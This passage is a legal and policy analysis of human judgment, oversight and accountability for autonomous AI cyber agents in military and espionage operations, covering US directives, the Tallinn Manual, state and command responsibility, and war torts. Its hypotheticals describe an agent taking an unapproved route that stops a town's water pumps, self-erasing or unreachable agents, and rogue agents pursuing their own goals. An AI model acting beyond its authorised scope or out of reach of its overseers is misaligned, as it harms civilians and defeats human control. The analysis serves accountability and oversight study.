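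An action's group also depends on the target. Scanning the shipyard's public servers is harmless enough, but scanning inside a power plant should require approval. In wartime, a commander might require only notice for actions against the engine supplier if it were an enemy company that made warship parts, but would have good reason to keep requiring approval if it were in a neutral country.

In wartime, it is also harder to decide what an agent should do when its commander doesn't respond. At the fuel depot, the agent is due to disable the server at 0400 and the ground attack starts at 0600. If the commander's link fails at 0350 and the agent treats silence as refusal, the enemy brigade will refuel and soldiers on the commander's side may die. The commander could instead approve the action the evening before and let the approval expire at 0430. But if headquarters postpones the attack at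 0355 and can't reach the agent, the agent will still disable the server, which will alert the enemy. Whether an officer accepts that risk might depend on how often their links fail and how often their attacks are postponed.

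## What law and policy require of human judgment

Armed forces limit which actions an officer may let an agent take alone. The best-known rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both the original directive and its 2023 revision exclude cyber operations.

### Directive 3000.09 and its cyber exclusion

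The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. It does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgment or require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and the weapons need senior approval again before troops receive them.

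Most of this would help the commander who sends an agent into the fuel depot, but the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", the first item on its list of exclusions.

That may change, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new version appears to have come out since. The order to update the directive does not mention the cyber exclusion, so a new version could easily keep it.

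In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. They are writing about drones and missiles, and their definition would not cover cyber agents unless the Pentagon also deleted the exclusion.

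Even deleting it might achieve less than expected, because the directive exempts weapons from senior review if they apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Shutting down a fuel-scheduling server arguably fits that description. The commander would have to exercise appropriate judgment, but senior officials might never review the agent.

Congress may write the phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, that they receive adequate monitoring data, and that the system records how it selected targets. The self-erasing agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE would have difficulty meeting those conditions. However, the human-responsibility clause applies to "the use of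 force", and most intrusions involve none.

### The rules that do cover cyber weapons

The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which sets new testing rules for cyber weapons, took effect on 15 July 2026. The Army's call for ECHOTRIBBLE proposals is dated the next day. The rules cover any code, including AI, that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect.

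Testers work through more than 20 considerations, including reliability, command and control, and whether someone else could take over the tool. They also estimate collateral damage, which includes disruption to civilian infrastructure and data. Before settling the test plan, they must identify possible interactions with critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. Evaluators must record the conditions in which the tool would fail, which the commander at the fuel depot needs to know.

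But the rules have no equivalent of "appropriate levels of human judgment", so an agent could pass every test and then run for a week with nobody watching. Evaluators are supposed to keep assessing a tool with data from real operations, though ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would supply very little of that data.

In an emergency, any combatant commander can waive some of the tests, but testers must complete them later. Unmodified public software is exempt, so the Army would have to test an agent's decision logic but not the ordinary scanner it uses, even when used inside a power plant. The rules also exclude most activity under intelligence law, so they would not normally cover an operation like the one against the shipyard.

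Some general AI policies fill part of the gap. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they use any kind of AI. NSPM-11 requires AI for national security to be controllable, meaning people can monitor it and take corrective action.

Some programmes may not follow such policies closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa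 Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction.

US targeting doctrine is becoming more open to autonomy. Bloomberg obtained an unpublished revision from April 2026, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision envisages a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but what that covers depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

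### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of Pentagon policy, but only during an armed conflict, and its strictest rules apply only to attacks. The usual guide for cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual does not bind governments. Under Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

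The order for the fuel depot, to stop a server for six hours without damaging anything, is a borderline case of an attack. The Tallinn Manual lawyers disagreed about whether loss of function is damage. Most thought it was if restoring the system would require replacing physical parts, which it would not here. France counts even a temporary, reversible loss of service. A French officer could therefore consider the order an attack when most of the Tallinn lawyers would not.

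Foreseeable indirect harm counts as well. If the server also schedules fuel for a hospital's generators and patients are likely to die without that fuel, the operation is an attack on either view.

An agent can also change an operation's legal classification after a lawyer has reviewed the order. If the lawyer approved only a temporary disruption but the agent damages the pumps, the agent has carried out an attack.

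### Whether a person can judge in advance

The main legal duties governing attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Most lawyers agree that these duties bind people and can't be transferred to a machine, but they disagree about when a person must make the judgments the duties require.

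On one view, a commander can exercise the required judgment beforehand by setting a weapon's limits. Wood's argument about control through planning tends to support this view, as does the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, under which the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons. But the campaign group Article 36 wants human judgment on each attack. Whether judgment beforehand is enough may depend on the legal duty in question.

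**Distinction** means directing attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A commander can decide the evening before an attack that a server supplying an armoured brigade is a military objective. The protocol supports the first view because it places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and planners work in advance.

That is convincing for one named server, but much less so for an order to disable whatever computers supply the brigade, because the agent then finds the targets and nobody has verified any of them. A description written in advance seems good enough only if two competent officers would pick the same machines from it. The agent must also recognise when it is unclear whether a target is civilian, since under the protocol an object normally used by civilians is presumed civilian unless there is reason to think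 otherwise.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. This judgment is always a forecast. A ship's crew, for example, makes it before launching a cruise missile that may fly for an hour, and few lawyers object to the crew judging that far ahead.

With an agent, both the expected advantage and the likely harm can change during the operation. If headquarters postpones the ground attack, the advantage disappears. If the agent finds forty unnamed customers in the delivery table, the likely harm may be much greater. Those who want a person to judge at the time say that software cannot reweigh the two.

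The other side can answer that the agent can leave the weighing to the commander. The commander could set a cap beforehand, such as no interruption of any civilian service for more than an hour, and have the agent stop when it reaches the cap. But a cautious cap will rule out some lawful attacks, and the agent still has to recognise a civilian service when it meets one.

**Precaution** is the hardest duty to fulfill in advance. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians and choose the least harmful feasible means, which they can mostly do while planning. But an attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and this may become apparent only after the agent has started.

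Stop conditions arguably satisfy this duty, since the commander has decided in advance what should end the attack. The objection is that facts have to become apparent to somebody, and a commander who deploys an agent that does not report back has made sure not to learn them. The commander could reply that the law requires only feasible precautions and that a report might have exposed the operation. That reply fails if an agent that reported a little more would have done the job just as well.

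No treaty sets a maximum time between the human judgment and the machine's action. The case for making that judgment in advance is good when the target is fixed and the operation is short, but it weakens as the agent gains new access and new targets.

**Weapons review** comes before all of this and is necessarily a human judgment. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews its weapons, under its own policy. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

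It is also unclear what lawyers should review. Reviewing every piece of attack code that an agent writes would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while a single review of the agent could be out of date as soon as someone installs a newer model. A sensible compromise would be to review the agent together with its permitted effects and blocked networks, and to repeat the review whenever any of these or the model changes. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for weapons whose algorithms or intended targets change substantially, but the directive does not cover cyber tools. The new testing rules leave the decision about retesting to a lead office in each part of the department.

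### Espionage and other operations below the threshold

None of these duties would apply to the shipyard, because the service is spying on a friendly country in peacetime. They would rarely apply to wartime espionage either, since copying a file does not injure anyone or damage anything. GTG-20006 stole the mail of drone-component makers during the war in Ukraine, but the theft alone was not an attack under Rule 92, and neither was the theft of personnel records in Taiwan. Most known operations by agents have been thefts or attempted thefts.

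In an armed conflict, the duty of constant care still offers some protection, because it covers military operations in general and not only attacks. Outside armed conflict, the service has to look to the ordinary law between states, which has no general ban on spying. That law does forbid coercive intervention in another state's internal affairs, but secretly stealing drawings is not coercive.

Sovereignty is more contested. France and many other governments consider it a rule that a cyber operation can violate even if it breaks no other rule. The United Kingdom regards it as a principle from which other rules follow, so an intrusion breaches international law only if it breaks some other rule. Under either view, the shipyard's own country will almost certainly treat the break-in as a crime under its domestic law.

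None of this law requires a person to approve any particular step. But its rules depend largely on effects, which gives the service a reason to limit its agents. If a careless scan disabled the dockside crane, many governments would call that a violation of sovereignty even if they tolerated the spying.

### Approval and notice in the United States

American law regulates who approves an operation and who is told about it much more closely than how people supervise it. The rules depend on whether an agency acts under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers intelligence, or Title 10, which covers the armed forces.

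| Type of operation | Who approves it | Who in Congress is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, meant to influence events abroad without the US role becoming known | The president, in a written finding | The intelligence committees, or eight leading members in extraordinary circumstances | Normally before it starts |
| Intelligence collection | The agency, under its general authority and internal rules | The intelligence committees | No fixed deadline for each operation |
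| Sensitive military cyber operation | The president, or someone with delegated authority | The defence committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Other offensive military cyber operation | The president, or someone with delegated authority | The defence committees | At a quarterly briefing |

A classified 2018 memorandum made it easier for the president to delegate military cyber operations to the defence secretary. An operation can count as sensitive if, for example, its risk of collateral effects or political retaliation is medium or high. The Pentagon must also notify Congress within 48 hours of using a cyber capability as a weapon.

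None of these categories depends on how autonomous an operation is. Congress could receive timely notice of a sensitive operation without learning whether a person had approved each step or an agent had run alone for a week.

In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed that a government should have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would confirm that officials had assessed proportionality and would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. Defensive tools would be exempt. Because officials could easily write an empty notice, the committee could question the reviewers in closed session and would then publish a redacted finding.

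They support their case partly by noting that a US raid against one named person requires notice within 48 hours, whereas one briefing covers a whole quarter of cyber operations. This comparison is too harsh because it overlooks the separate 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations in section 395 of Title 10. Their historical cases are not ideal either, because none of them (Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure) is known to have used agents of the current kind.

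The proposal would still add something, because the notification period would start when someone authorises the operation and the notice would have to mention autonomy. It would do little to stop an operation in progress. The Taiwan campaign lasted four days, so a committee told 72 hours after it began would have learned of it on the last day. The main benefit would be a record held outside the executive.

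Malik and colleagues also identify a loophole in their own design. If the duty depended on an internal finding about who commanded the system, officials could avoid the duty by never making that finding. Malik and colleagues would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

### Britain's ministers and its oversight committee

Britain gives ministers a larger role in approving espionage. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a secretary of state can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain. One authorisation can cover a whole class of acts, so a minister may sign one without considering a particular target, let alone an AI agent's next step.

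Parliament is told less than Congress about operations in progress. Its Intelligence and Security Committee can demand secret information, and its remit includes the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations. But Malik and colleagues point to a clause in the Justice and Security Act 2013 that lets the committee examine a particular operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is not part of an ongoing one. The prime minister can therefore block scrutiny of their own government by withholding agreement.

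They found similar obstacles in most of the six democracies they compared, and concluded that at most one, the United States, had committees that could lawfully receive their 72-hour notice today, and only for operations under Title 50. This conclusion is a little too strong for Britain. The same clause lets the committee consider information that the agencies or departments volunteer, so ministers could start sending notices without a new law, though Parliament could not make them do so.

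Malik and colleagues would like other countries to copy Canada's compromise. A Canadian minister can stop a parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would be injurious, but the minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation starts.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a treaty on conventional weapons. The expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so any participating state can block a result. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026, and states would still have to ratify any binding agreement the conference produced.

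The group's draft covers lethal systems that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. It clearly excludes an agent that steals drawings, but it might cover one that shut down a hospital's power if governments accepted that software alone can be a weapon. The drafters, however, had drones and missiles in mind.

Separate UN talks deal with how states behave in cyberspace. In 2015, a group of governments agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. In July 2025, governments agreed to move the talks into a permanent forum from 2026.

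These norms apply to AI agents as they do to any other tool a state uses. A government that uses an agent to wreck a power grid breaks them just as it would if it used human hackers. But the norms aren't binding, they don't prohibit ordinary espionage, and none of the 11 requires a person to approve what an agent does.

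## Responsibility of states and commanders

Suppose two countries are at war, and a colonel on one side orders an AI agent to disable a server at an enemy air base that is used to direct air defences. The agent finds that a civilian water utility has a maintenance connection to the base. An operator approves the route through the utility based on a summary that calls it a "third-party relay". While moving through the utility's network, the agent restarts a controller it doesn't recognise. The pumps stop, and a town of 40,000 people has no running water for three days. The agent then disables the server as ordered.

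Nobody can punish the agent, but the state, the colonel and the operator may still be legally responsible for the damage under different bodies of law, even though the colonel didn't intend to harm the town and the operator didn't know about the pumps.

### Conduct that counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers, wrote a set of articles on when one state is responsible to another. Courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for an act if the act legally counts as its own, which lawyers call attribution, and breaches one of its obligations.

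Attribution is easy in this case. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, and a military cyber command is a state organ. Malik and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the last step. Other writers often use Article 8, which deals with private groups and can require proof of close control, but this makes attribution unnecessarily hard.

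Samuli Haataja reaches the same conclusion in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021) by treating the agent as a tool. The officials who buy, program and launch it all act for the state, so its unexpected actions are also the state's conduct. Part of this reasoning is out of date, because it assumes that people fix an agent's behaviour in advance through its code, which nobody does with a language model. But the conclusion still holds because people chose to launch the agent. A government couldn't avoid responsibility by making its agents legal persons, since attribution depends on an entity's real connection to the state.

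If the colonel had banned the use of civilian networks and the operator had approved the route anyway, the state could still be responsible. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for officials who disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. A 1929 decision held Mexico responsible for soldiers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and later killed him, because they had worn their uniforms and used their barracks.

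The state is still responsible if the agent ignores its instructions, because Article 7 concerns the official who used the agent. The state is not responsible if the official used it for purely private ends, such as sabotaging a rival of the family business. Even then, Haataja expects the attack to look official if it came through servers that investigators already associate with the state.

The state is liable only if the operation is attributable to it and breached a rule. Intent matters only if that rule requires it. Additional Protocol I forbids disabling drinking-water installations for the specific purpose of denying people water, and nobody here had that purpose. The duty to take feasible precautions can be breached without any such purpose. If the unit never checked whose networks lay between it and the air base, the state has probably breached that duty, even if no single person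 was much to blame. But if the unit did everything feasible and the expected harm was not excessive, there may be no breach and the town may get no compensation.

The government might plead force majeure, which under Article 23 excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to comply. A state can't use this excuse if it assumed the risk, and launching an agent that picks its own routes looks very much like doing so.

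If there was a breach, the state owes full reparation, which here probably means paying for the repairs and other losses. It owes this to the other government, which may not pass the money on to the town.

### Contractors and loosely tied hackers

A company may also run the agent. If the law of the colonel's country empowers the company to carry out offensive operations for the state, its conduct in that role counts as the state's own under Article 5, even when it exceeds its authority. Without such a law, the other government has to rely on Article 8, which covers private groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

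Under Article 8, attribution to the state depends largely on whether the damage was incidental to the job it assigned. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a company that attacks one country's industrial systems on a state's behalf, with malware that then spreads to a third country. It attributes that damage to the state, but would not do so if the company had stolen the malware and used it on a target of its own. By this reasoning, the damage to the pumps is attributable to the state, because the agent entered the water utility to reach the air base. If the company had added ransomware to earn money from the utility, the ransomware attack would be the company's own crime.

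Attributing an operation to a state is much harder if patriotic hackers launched the agent with encouragement and attack code from an intelligence service. The Tallinn Manual treats that support as insufficient. The standard comes from a 1986 International Court of Justice judgment on American support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. As Malik and colleagues summarise it, even financing and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning an operation as a whole would not suffice. The state must have effective control of the specific operation in which the violation happens. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser standard of "overall control", but it was deciding which rules of war applied, which the International Law Commission treats as a separate issue.

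Autonomous agents make it harder to assess whether a state has effective control over hackers. The Tallinn Manual takes effective control to include the power to order an operation to stop. A government that controlled the hackers may lose that power once the agent is inside a closed network where nobody can reach it. Haataja would judge control as of when the hackers programmed and launched the agent. That seems right, because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by choosing an agent that nobody can recall.

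Instructions are usually easier to prove than control, but lawyers disagree about how specific they must be. The International Court of Justice has required instructions for each operation, while the jurist James Crawford thought open-ended instructions could cover acts incidental to the task. An order to disable the air defences by Thursday would probably meet either test, even if the agent works out every step, but an order to make trouble for the enemy might meet neither.

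Companies often call hackers "state-sponsored", as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but the term doesn't establish whether a state is legally responsible, because it can mean salaried officers, contractors or criminals whom a government tolerates. Under Article 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can also become responsible for an operation by later adopting it as its own, though praising the hackers is not enough.

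### Stopping attacks from one's own territory

A government may be at fault for failing to stop hackers even if it did not direct them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

Governments disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. According to France and the Tallinn Manual, a state that knows someone is using its territory to do serious harm to another country must take reasonable steps to stop it. The United Kingdom has said that state practice does not yet establish a binding rule, and the UN's version is a voluntary norm.

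Even if the duty is binding, it makes a government responsible only for its own failure to act. It also depends on the government knowing about the operation, and that knowledge may come too late when agents carry it out. If hackers in a neighbouring country launched the agent that stopped the pumps, that country's government could reasonably seize their servers once it knew, but this would achieve little if the agent was already running by itself inside the utility.

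### Finding out who sent the agent

Before it can make any legal claim, the town's government has to find out who sent the agent. This step, called technical attribution, depends on evidence. For the NotPetya worm, Malik and colleagues list evidence from the 2020 American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, including reused code for stealing passwords and wiping disks, and servers that overlapped with an earlier intrusion. Legal attribution is simple if the indictment is right, because those officers served in a state organ. But no public record shows who authorised the worm to spread beyond Ukraine, and a prosecutor would need that evidence in a case against a commander.

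Code is weaker evidence of who carried out an attack when everyone uses the same agents. Anyone can download OpenClaw or Hermes, so traces of either barely narrow the list of suspects. Some habits that once identified a hacking team, such as the way it names files, may now come from the model. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) adds that thousands of agents can act for one person with few outward signs of whom they serve, and that machine-generated false signals can mislead investigators. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million agent accounts run by only about 17,000 people. An attacker could also mislead investigators by telling an agent to write its notes in another country's language.

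Servers, payments, choice of victims and working hours can still help investigators identify the people behind an operation, and these don't necessarily change when the software does. An agent that erases itself, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, removes the traces on the victim's machines but not the records that internet providers and neighbouring networks keep. It may also destroy the state's best evidence that the damage to the utility was an accident.

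Agents can also help investigators by writing down far more than most human hackers would. The files exposed in the Taiwan and DeepSeek cases revealed the operators' language and targets, but none of the published material includes an order from a government. This is unsurprising, because an agent's workspace records the operator's instructions to the agent, while an official's instructions to the operator are more likely to be given in a contract or a phone call. Legal attribution may depend on the official's instructions. An attacker could also plant false files for investigators to find.

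Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for cryptographic identities that would show whether an agent or a person is behind an interaction, and for action logs that others can audit. These would help an army prove what its own agents did, but a spy service that wants to deny an operation will not register its agents.

### What the colonel and the operator knew

A war crime requires a person with a guilty mind, but state responsibility does not. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), a commander who, with intent or knowledge, uses an agent to carry out a prohibited act is guilty as a perpetrator. For example, a colonel who sends an agent to cut off a town's water to harm its residents is as guilty as one who bombs the pumps for the same purpose.

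At the International Criminal Court, knowledge of a result means awareness that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court interprets as virtual certainty. Neither the colonel nor an operator who saw only the words "third-party relay" had that awareness.

The harder case is recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Suppose the agent had crashed a bystander's system in 3 of 20 tests and the colonel still sent it. A 15 percent risk is far below virtual certainty, and Buchan and Tsagourias note that the International Criminal Court's standard excludes recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. *War Torts* (2016), by law professor Rebecca Crootof, also treats it as enough for direct liability. The colonel's guilt might therefore depend on which court's standard applies.

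One argument for holding the colonel responsible is that an agent is a weapon like any other. Judges ask what the person who fired a missile knew and wanted, and they can ask the same about the person who launched an agent. This argument fits existing law well, but it assumes that the person, rather than the agent, is the one acting. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that would treat the strike as the weapon's own act.

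The argument fails, though, when nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, because the colonel then launched it without the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues more generally that accidents with military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes if no human had intent or knowledge.

That article replies to Kevin Jon Heller, who compares machine mistakes with human ones. A pilot who honestly mistakes a bus for an army truck normally commits no war crime either, so the gap is not unique to machines. Heller's comparison is a good answer for a single accident, but a weaker one for an army that launches hundreds of agents knowing that some will go wrong, because the army can foresee the total harm even if it can't tell which agent will cause it. International criminal law has no obvious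 way to punish such a launch.

Military discipline also covers carelessness that falls far short of a war crime. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which could apply to an operator who never asked what the relay was or a colonel who never asked for a map of the route.

### Whether an agent can be a subordinate

Prosecutors can also turn to command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control of the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. Because "should have known" covers negligence, the doctrine looks promising for prosecuting careless commanders.

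Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that international criminal law has largely assumed human agents capable of intent, knowledge and control, and argues that the law's forms of responsibility must now evolve.

Buchan and Tsagourias think an AI agent can already be a subordinate, because a commander can give it orders, monitor it, change its instructions and withdraw it, much as with soldiers. They see command responsibility as punishing the commander's own neglect of duty, so in their view the agent need only commit a prohibited act and need not have a guilty mind. They make an exception for a rogue agent that pursues a goal of its own, because the commander no longer has effective control of it.

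They set a demanding standard for commanders, who can't use a lack of technical expertise as an excuse. A commander should have known of the danger if the agent had mistaken a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, or perhaps if an available update would have helped it tell them apart. They also say that a reasonable commander would not deploy an agent where they can't control it or predict what it will do. The colonel would find it hard to meet that requirement on almost any unfamiliar network.

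Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Armies redirect, replace and withdraw all their weapons, including non-autonomous ones. The doctrine requires commanders to punish soldiers who commit crimes or hand them over to a court, and a commander can't do either with an agent. A machine also can't have the guilty mind that a crime requires, so the commander has no crime to answer for. Buchan and Tsagourias had argued that commanders remain liable when soldiers kill while mentally impaired. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional among soldiers, while a machine always lacks a guilty mind.

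Spadaro has the better argument about the law as it stands. Treating the agent as a subordinate also wouldn't make every commander liable. Malik and colleagues cite the *Blaškić* case, in which appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for liability. The judges required information that had put the commander on notice, and awareness of just any risk was not enough. The Rome Statute's wording is broader, but a fast agent may do harm before the commander has any warning. Crootof, whom Spadaro quotes, thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for acts they could neither predict nor punish.

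Command responsibility still applies between the colonel and the operator, because the operator is a human subordinate. If the operator knowingly approved an unlawful attack on the utility, and the colonel should have known and did nothing, the colonel can be guilty too. But if the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent.

### War torts

In *War Torts*, Crootof proposes a remedy for cases like this, in which an autonomous weapon does something that looks like a war crime although nobody intended it or acted recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and courts in many countries make companies pay for damage from very dangerous activities even if the companies were careful. Crootof would similarly hold states responsible for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault.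 The town's government would still have to show whose agent it was and what it did, but not what the colonel knew or how carefully the operator read the summary.

Crootof's proposal may add little where states are already responsible without proof of intent, as they are under many rules. It would add most for rules that a state can breach only by being careless, such as the duty to take precautions. But if the proposal still requires a violation of the law of war, it might not cover an unavoidable accident. If it covered all harm from agents, a state would have to pay for damage that it could lawfully cause with a bomb without paying, which might encourage it to use the bomb.

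Enforcement is also a problem because foreign courts generally can't hear claims against a state for what its armed forces do in war, and no international court can take such a case without the consent of the states involved. Governments would therefore have to agree to a scheme that exposes them to large bills.

War torts have a further weakness in cyber operations, because an attacker that stays hidden pays no compensation. Strict liability might even encourage governments to hide their role by using contractors and agents that erase themselves. The scheme would probably work best in an open war, where the attacker's identity is not in doubt. Some will also object that compensation lets states treat a wrong as a routine expense. But Crootof means war torts to work alongside criminal law, so a reckless commander could still face trial, and a finance ministry that has to pay for accidents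 has a reason to ask how well the military tests its agents.

### How the facts change the answer

The table gives the most likely answers for the water utility. In the first row, nobody checked whose networks lay on the route. The later rows vary the case.

| Facts | State | Colonel | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the route | Probably owes reparation for failing to take precautions | Probably no war crime, but perhaps discipline | The same |
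| The unit had tested the agent and blocked every civilian network it could find | Perhaps owes nothing | Perhaps nothing to answer for | Perhaps nothing to answer for |
| The summary named the utility and warned that the pumps would stop | Owes reparation if the expected harm was excessive or avoidable | Depends on what the colonel knew or should have known | Perhaps a war crime, if they knew the harm would be clearly excessive |
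| The same agent had stopped another utility's pumps a month before | Almost certainly owes reparation | Serious dereliction, and perhaps a crime where recklessness is enough | Depends on whether anyone had told them |
| The colonel wanted to cut off the town's water | Owes reparation | Guilty of a war crime | Guilty if they knew and approved anyway |
| The utility is in a neutral country | Probably answers to that country too, whatever anyone intended | Much the same as in the first row | Much the same as in the first row |
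| Loosely tied hackers launched the agent | Probably not responsible for the attack, but perhaps for failing to stop it | Not involved | The hackers answer for their own crimes |

The third row gives operators a bad reason to prefer vague summaries, since an operator who never reads about the pumps can't know about them. An army can counter this by requiring operators to identify the owner of every network on a route before approving the route. An operator who skips that step is guilty of dereliction, even if a prosecutor couldn't prove that the operator knew about the pumps.

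A commander also has duties after an autonomous agent has caused harm. Buchan and Tsagourias would require the commander to correct the defect or withdraw the agent after it commits a crime, and it would be sensible to do the same after an accident. They would also expect a successor who learns of the crime to deal with it, although courts have so far declined to hold successors responsible for crimes committed before they took command.

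Their most awkward suggestion is that a commander may have to warn the enemy about an agent that nobody can reach, if it is in a closed network and might commit a crime there. Here, the colonel would have to tell the other side that an agent was in the utility's network, which would reveal the route to the air base. Few commanders would do that willingly, but if the colonel says nothing when the agent is likely to stop the pumps again, it will be much harder to call the second failure an accident.

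## Responsibility of operators, toolmakers and AI companies

Armies give their officers duties and have courts to enforce them. Hackers, the programmers who publish agent software, and the companies that train models mostly work outside that system, and several of them usually contribute to the same intrusion. Philosophers have argued since 2004 that when a machine chooses its own actions, there may be nobody to blame for the harm it causes, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

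### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued from four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
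3. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast or has better information than they do.
4. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work.

An ordinary machine's instruction manual sets out what the machine will do. An operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility, and the maker is responsible only if the machine does something else. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody could write such a manual for a learning machine, so some of the harm these machines cause will be nobody's responsibility unless morality and law change.

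The model inside an AI agent usually does not learn while it works. But nobody can list its actions beforehand either, so the argument applies almost as well to agents.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an earlier paper than Article 36's of the same name, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow's premises are about war:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
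2. The programmers can't, if they warned buyers of the weapon's limits and could not predict or control its choices.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence a truly autonomous weapon without determining what it does.
4. The weapon can't, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to escape their commanders' control but can't be held responsible for what they do. Matthias expects people to keep using learning machines and wants new rules for them. Sparrow's first premise is about killing, so it hardly applies to stolen boat drawings, whereas Matthias' argument covers any kind of harm.

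### Three replies

Armies usually reply that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk, as an artillery officer does when a shell may land off target. On this view, a person can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't control if they controlled the decision to launch. Sparrow answers that a weapon that picks its targets is different from one that may miss them, and that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more for itself.

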